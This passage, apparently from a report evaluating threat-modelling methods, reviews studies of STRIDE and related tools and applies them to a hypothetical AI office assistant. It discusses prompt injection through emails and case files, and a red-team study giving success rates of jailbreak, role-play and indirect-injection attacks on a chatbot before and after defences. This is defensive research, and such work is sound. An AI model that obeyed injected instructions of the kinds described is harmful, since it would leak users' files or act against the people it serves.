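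For this worksheet, the company should sort by severity and then look for controls that cover several rows. A check on who may read a file would stop the leak, and also the misdirected file if the other Anna has no right to read it. The company could build that check first and the one for invented rules next. It can deal with the wrong dates after that, unless it counts them and finds that they already do more harm than the other failures are likely to.

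## Evidence that the methods find and prioritise the right problems

A worksheet can rank its rows sensibly and still omit the worst failure. Rereading the worksheet won't reveal the omission, so someone has to compare it with the system's actual problems. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) notes that Microsoft had published no evidence of how well the element-by-element version of STRIDE works, although the method was by then thirteen years old.

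University researchers have since tested it, mostly on ordinary software. They usually start with an answer key, a list of threats they consider correct, and calculate some or all of these figures for each team:

precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported ÷ all threats in the answer key

productivity = correct threats reported ÷ hours worked

Recall is the direct measure of coverage. It is also the hardest to trust, because it requires a complete answer key.

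### Coverage in ordinary software

In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) gave 45 master's students the documentation of a home monitoring system, which reads household sensors and alerts the owner to events such as smoke. The students worked in 22 small teams and had about two hours. Twelve teams applied STRIDE to each element of their diagrams, and the other ten applied it to each interaction, such as a device sending a command to the gateway.

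| Average per team | Element by element | Interaction by interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Correct threats per hour | 2.5 | 3.57 |

More than half of the threats the students reported were marked wrong, but the marking was strict. An entry with no description or no stated assumption was marked wrong even if it named the right element and category. At least one team in each group listed large numbers of categories without explaining the threats. The longest list had 70 entries, 63 of which were marked wrong.

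The experiment found no significant difference between the variants, but precision varied so much between teams (the standard deviation was about 0.27) that an experiment of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 or more. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two variants were equally precise to within 0.05, but could not show that they were. With so much variation, they would have needed roughly 500 teams per variant to do so.

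They were replicating a 2018 experiment by Tuma and Scandariato, in which 110 students worked in larger teams for about four hours. Precision was higher in that experiment, at 0.62 and 0.58, but the extra people and time could each explain that. The replication didn't measure recall. The 2018 experiment did, but Tuma's later papers give conflicting accounts of the result. The 2019 paper reports that the experiment found no significant difference in recall between the variants, while the replication reports that it found one.

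The types of threat that students missed are more informative for the office assistant. In the replication, teams found fewer repudiation and elevation of privilege threats than threats in the other four categories. Mbaka and Tuma saw the same pattern in the 2018 experiment and in a 2015 study of STRIDE by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen. Mbaka and Tuma suggest that students may not understand how an attacker gets from a weakness to repudiation or elevation of privilege.

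Under STRIDE's original definitions, the supplier's injected email is elevation of privilege. A team of novices might therefore be weakest in the category that includes the assistant's most serious threat. This extrapolates from a home monitoring system, but it is a reason to ask about prompt injection by name, as Shostack does in PHANTOM-B.

### Coverage in AI systems

*Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (Sharif, 2023) tested the coverage of a tool called ThreatFinder on a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it. Four experts in security and data science had already listed 44 threats to the platform. Seven other people, including a pharmacist and a lawyer, then placed symbols for AI assets, such as training data, on a diagram of the platform, and ThreatFinder looked up the matching threats in a database.

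Four of the seven found all 44 threats, but their lists also contained a great deal else.

| Participant | Entries in the list | Share matching the experts' 44 |
|---|---|---|
| First data scientist | 1,668 | 2.6% |
| Second data scientist | 901 | 4.9% |
| Software graduate | 296 | 14.9% |
| Pharmacist | 1,232 | 3.6% |

The perfect recall was almost automatic, because ThreatFinder's database held 96 distinct threats, including all 44 from the experts, and the tool selected them by six broad categories of asset. Sharif acknowledges that a participant who knew this could have received the whole database by putting one asset from each category anywhere on the diagram. The other three participants fell short because they left out a category or chose the wrong filters, so their lower recall is weak evidence of how well they could recognise a threat.

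Only 96 distinct threats were available, so most of the 1,668 entries must have been repeats. At a minute per entry, that list would take about 28 hours to read, and the shortest one would take five hours. Some of the extra entries may have been real threats the experts had missed, but Sharif still considered the number of false positives excessive.

von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, describe the same experiment and report the four successes without the lengths of the lists. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these people would have done as well with a printed copy of the 96 threats.

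The 2024 paper also has a case study of a legal advisory company that wanted a language model to draft objection letters from its customer records and from case files supplied by an outside service. A software architect drew the system in an extended version of the tool, with confidentiality as the main goal and customer data as the main asset. Filters then cut the suggested threats to three: sensitive data leaking through the prompt, sensitive data in the model's output, and theft from the customer database. The company already faced the third threat. The first two led to sensible controls, such as anonymising the prompts, logging inputs and outputs, and having a person check each letter.

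Prompt injection is missing from this shortlist. Text from the case files apparently reaches the model, since the company worried that copyrighted passages from them might appear in its letters. Someone could therefore plant an instruction in a document that ends up in a case file. But the architect had set the case files aside because they were not directly critical to the company. This filter kept data an attacker might want but excluded a possible route of attack. Applied to the office assistant, it would keep the payroll and exclude the supplier's email.

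The human check on each letter would limit the damage, but a reviewer looking for leaked customer data might miss an argument weakened by a planted sentence.

### Repeatability

The seven ThreatFinder participants had the same diagram and description of the clinical platform. Sharif first asked them which of six security properties the platform most needed to protect, and they chose five different combinations. One participant left out confidentiality, although the platform was designed for health data. Von der Assen and colleagues write that the participants agreed with the experts about the security properties, which is hard to reconcile with Sharif's results.

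The student teams also differed greatly, with precision ranging from 0 to 0.87 and productivity from 0 to almost 11 correct threats an hour. Results differed far more between teams than between variants. These figures don't show whether two teams with similar scores found the same threats or gave them the same labels.

In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested language models as threat analysts. They gave eight small open models descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied to each. A threat could belong to several categories. The answer key, taken from one earlier study, marked 14 of the 36 possible threat-category pairs as correct.

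The researchers scored each set of answers with F1, which penalises both missed labels and wrong ones:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

They then lowered the score if some answers were unusable, for instance because a model's output included a category outside STRIDE's six. The best of 52 combinations of model and settings found 11 of the 14 labels and added 7 wrong ones, for a score of 68.75%. A program that ticked all six categories for every threat would score 56%, and only eight of the 52 combinations scored higher.

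The experiment shows that these models are poor at applying STRIDE labels. Many of the errors come from the models, so it doesn't show that the labels are ambiguous. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, assigned 12 labels with its standard chat format and 27 without it, although the threats and category names were the same. All eight models were small by current standards, and the larger ones generally did better, so the scores are not a good guide to how the strongest models would perform.

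Some errors might still come from unclear categories. In one description, an attacker could eavesdrop on traffic, and replaying it could then lead to spoofing and tampering. Whether those two labels apply depends on how far the analyst follows the consequences, and the labels for EchoLeak differed for the same reason. To separate a model's mistakes from unclear categories, researchers would have to ask several human experts to label the same threats independently, because a threat on which experts disagree is a poor test of a model.

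In a rare comparison, Tuma and colleagues examined what two teams of experienced analysts found in the same system, software that lets a driver or technician update a vehicle's control units from a phone. Three of the five researchers worked at Volvo. The teams found 19 different correct threats between them, but only six were on both lists. Four of those six were high-priority, and they included every high-priority threat that the less successful team found. This suggests that agreement may be better for serious threats than for minor ones. However, the teams deliberately used different methods, so the comparison isn't a clean measure of repeatability.

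### Ranking threats at Volvo

One team of three at Volvo used ordinary STRIDE. They listed the threats first and prioritised them afterwards. The other team, of four, used eSTRIDE, which considers risk first. In eSTRIDE, analysts begin by marking on the diagram which assets are valuable, which properties of each asset matter most, and which parts they assume are already secure. They then follow the important assets through the system and skip threats to anything else.

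After three hours of training, each team had six hours for the analysis.

| | STRIDE | Risk-first |
|---|---|---|
| Threats listed | 27 | 13 |
| Correct, high priority | 4 | 8 |
| Correct, medium priority | 2 | 1 |
| Correct, low priority | 6 | 4 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The risk-first team's list was half as long as the STRIDE team's but contained twice as many high-priority threats. Its members spent more time working out how an attack would happen. For one threat to the phone app, they described which data an attacker could collect and what that data would give access to. The STRIDE team wrote "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The researchers could not tell from this description whether the team had identified a real weakness.

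Tuma and colleagues report 100% precision for both teams, but they left vague entries out of the calculation. If they had counted those entries as wrong, the STRIDE team's precision would have been 44%, close to the students'. The apparent gap between experts and students therefore depends partly on how researchers score vague entries.

The STRIDE team found important threats sooner than the team that started with risk. It found three of its four high-priority threats on the first day of analysis, while the risk-first team found only one that day because it was still extending its diagram. A company that can spare only an afternoon might do better with ordinary STRIDE. The STRIDE team also finished about an hour early and might have found more threats if it had used the remaining time.

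The risk-first team missed six threats of medium or low priority that the STRIDE team found. It skipped three because of its rules and judged the other three infeasible. These omissions were worthwhile in this case, but the approach depends on correct assumptions about what is already secure. If an analyst of the office assistant assumed that the mailbox was safe because the mail server scans incoming messages, they would skip flow 4 and miss the injected email.

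The experiment also had only one team per method, which is very little evidence. The risk-first team had an extra member, a trainee, and the STRIDE team's domain expert arrived half an hour late on the second day of analysis. Tuma and colleagues had invented the risk-first method, and Tuma assigned the priorities, which her industry co-authors then checked. The researchers acknowledge that the teams' different ways of working together may explain part of the result. The experiment therefore gives a company a reason to try identifying its most important assets first, but not a reason to expect twice as many serious findings.

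*The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and Redmiles, 2018) followed its participants for longer. Its 25 practitioners used Center of Gravity, a technique borrowed from nineteenth-century military strategy that also starts with the most important risks. According to Tuma and colleagues' summary, the practitioners produced highly accurate results and still considered threat analysis useful 30 and 120 days later. The follow-up is valuable because a team's enthusiasm often fades after a workshop. But practitioners' opinion of a method is weaker evidence than a count of attacks prevented, and the technique was neither STRIDE nor FMEA.

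### Ranking AI risks by expected loss

The legal advisory company ranked its risks by financial loss. Its experts estimated ranges for how often each kind of loss might happen in ten years and how much it would cost. The tool converted these ranges into probability distributions and simulated the outcome 100,000 times. The tool's "pessimistic" result is a loss that the company has a 20% chance of exceeding.

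| Risk | Events in ten years | Loss per event (CHF) | Upper limits multiplied (CHF) | Pessimistic result (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 200,000 | 233,629 |
| Lost customers | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 2,500,000 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 300,000 | 582,141 |

The experts gave their ranges with 90% or 95% confidence, so a total above the product of the two upper limits should be rare. But the tool gives at least a 20% chance of such a total for each of the three risks. It probably converts the ranges into distributions incorrectly.

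The order of the three risks is still plausible, because lost customers are by far the largest risk in the experts' own estimates. But the amounts matter when deciding whether to build the system at all. Von der Assen and colleagues suggest that customer losses could be a strategic risk for the company, and an inflated simulation makes that conclusion look better supported than it is. They concede that nobody can prove such estimates correct while data on AI incidents is so scarce.

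### Whether the method chose the mitigation

A ranking is useful if it leads a team to better mitigations. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz came closer than the other AI studies to testing this, because they attacked their chatbot before and after changing it. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 80% to 15% overall. The table shows the results by type of attack, with ten prompts for each type.

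| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Instruction split into pieces across an email | 90% | 20% |
| Manipulated context | 80% | 15% |
| Escalating role-play | 85% | 20% |
| Indirect injection through retrieved documents | 75% | 10% |

Some of the rates, such as 85%, are impossible with 30 responses. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points would explain them, so the figures may be correct but imprecise. Repeating a prompt adds little information, so it is safer to treat the sample size as 50 prompts than as 150 responses. The 95% confidence interval around the final rate of 15% is then about 8% to 27% for this set of prompts.

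Direct jailbreaks fell by 60 percentage points, almost as much as indirect injections, even though stripping markup from documents and wrapping emails in tags should do little about an attack that a user types into the chat. The researchers may have made other changes to the system prompt, or they may have delivered all the attacks through emails. Without knowing which, an engineer can't tell whether tags alone would produce the same improvement.

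They also didn't report whether the chatbot still answered genuine customers properly, which matters because a chatbot could resist every injected email by ignoring all emails.

Even if the changes worked, the improvement may not be due to the method. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz used their framework to identify the emails in the context window as a critical route for attacks. They rated indirect injection 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and the product, 20, counts as critical. That score means a team should act quickly, but the choice of tags doesn't follow from it. Developers already used tags against prompt injection, so an engineer who had read about the problem could have chosen them without drawing a diagram. No second team worked on the same chatbot without the framework, so the study can't show how much the method contributed beyond ordinary knowledge.

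After the changes, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz lowered the likelihood from 4 to 2, which halved the score and made the risk medium. But their likelihood scale is based on the resources, tools and expertise an attacker needs, and wrapping emails in tags hardly changes those. The new rating seems to reflect the lower success rate, which isn't part of the scale. They acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement and plan a study with several assessors.

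### A comparison for language-model applications

None of these studies randomly assigned teams to different methods for analysing a language-model application and then measured how much harm their mitigations prevented. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes part of a suitable design, but for ordinary software. The researchers plan to give practitioners a list of threats, half of them bogus, and ask which are real. They can then count the real threats that people reject and the bogus ones they accept. Some participants will also receive a data-flow diagram, advice from a language model, or both. The researchers tried out the design with 41 students.

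One of Mbaka and Tuma's examples shows how hard it is to write the answer key. In it, the threat is that a stranger could submit code to a company's GitHub repository. They call this threat bogus because GitHub lets owners protect a repository against such changes. But an owner has to turn that protection on, so by this reasoning the right answer depends on a setting that the threat's description doesn't mention.

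For the office assistant, researchers could avoid this problem by building a working copy with faults that they have triggered themselves. These might include an email that makes the assistant send out a file, a payroll document with the wrong access list, an address lookup that picks the wrong Anna, and old orders left in the index. The mix should include failures with and without an attacker, so that it doesn't favour STRIDE or FMEA.

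The researchers would randomly assign teams to STRIDE, FMEA, PHANTOM-B, or no prescribed method, and give every team the same number of hours. Each team would submit a ranked list of problems and choose three changes to the assistant. Engineers would build the changes without knowing which team had chosen them. Testers would then attack each version, adapting when an attack failed, and run a set of everyday tasks on it. The researchers would compare how much harm remained and what share of the everyday tasks the assistant still completed.

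The teams with no prescribed method would show how much people can achieve with ordinary knowledge alone, a comparison the chatbot study lacked. Agreement between teams in the same group about the underlying faults would measure repeatability.

Such an experiment would need about 30 teams per group, or 120 in all, to detect a difference of 0.2 in precision between two methods, if precision varied as much as it did among the students. Building the changes would take less work than that number suggests, because many teams would ask for the same ones, such as a limit on who can receive a file, and the engineers would need to build each change only once.
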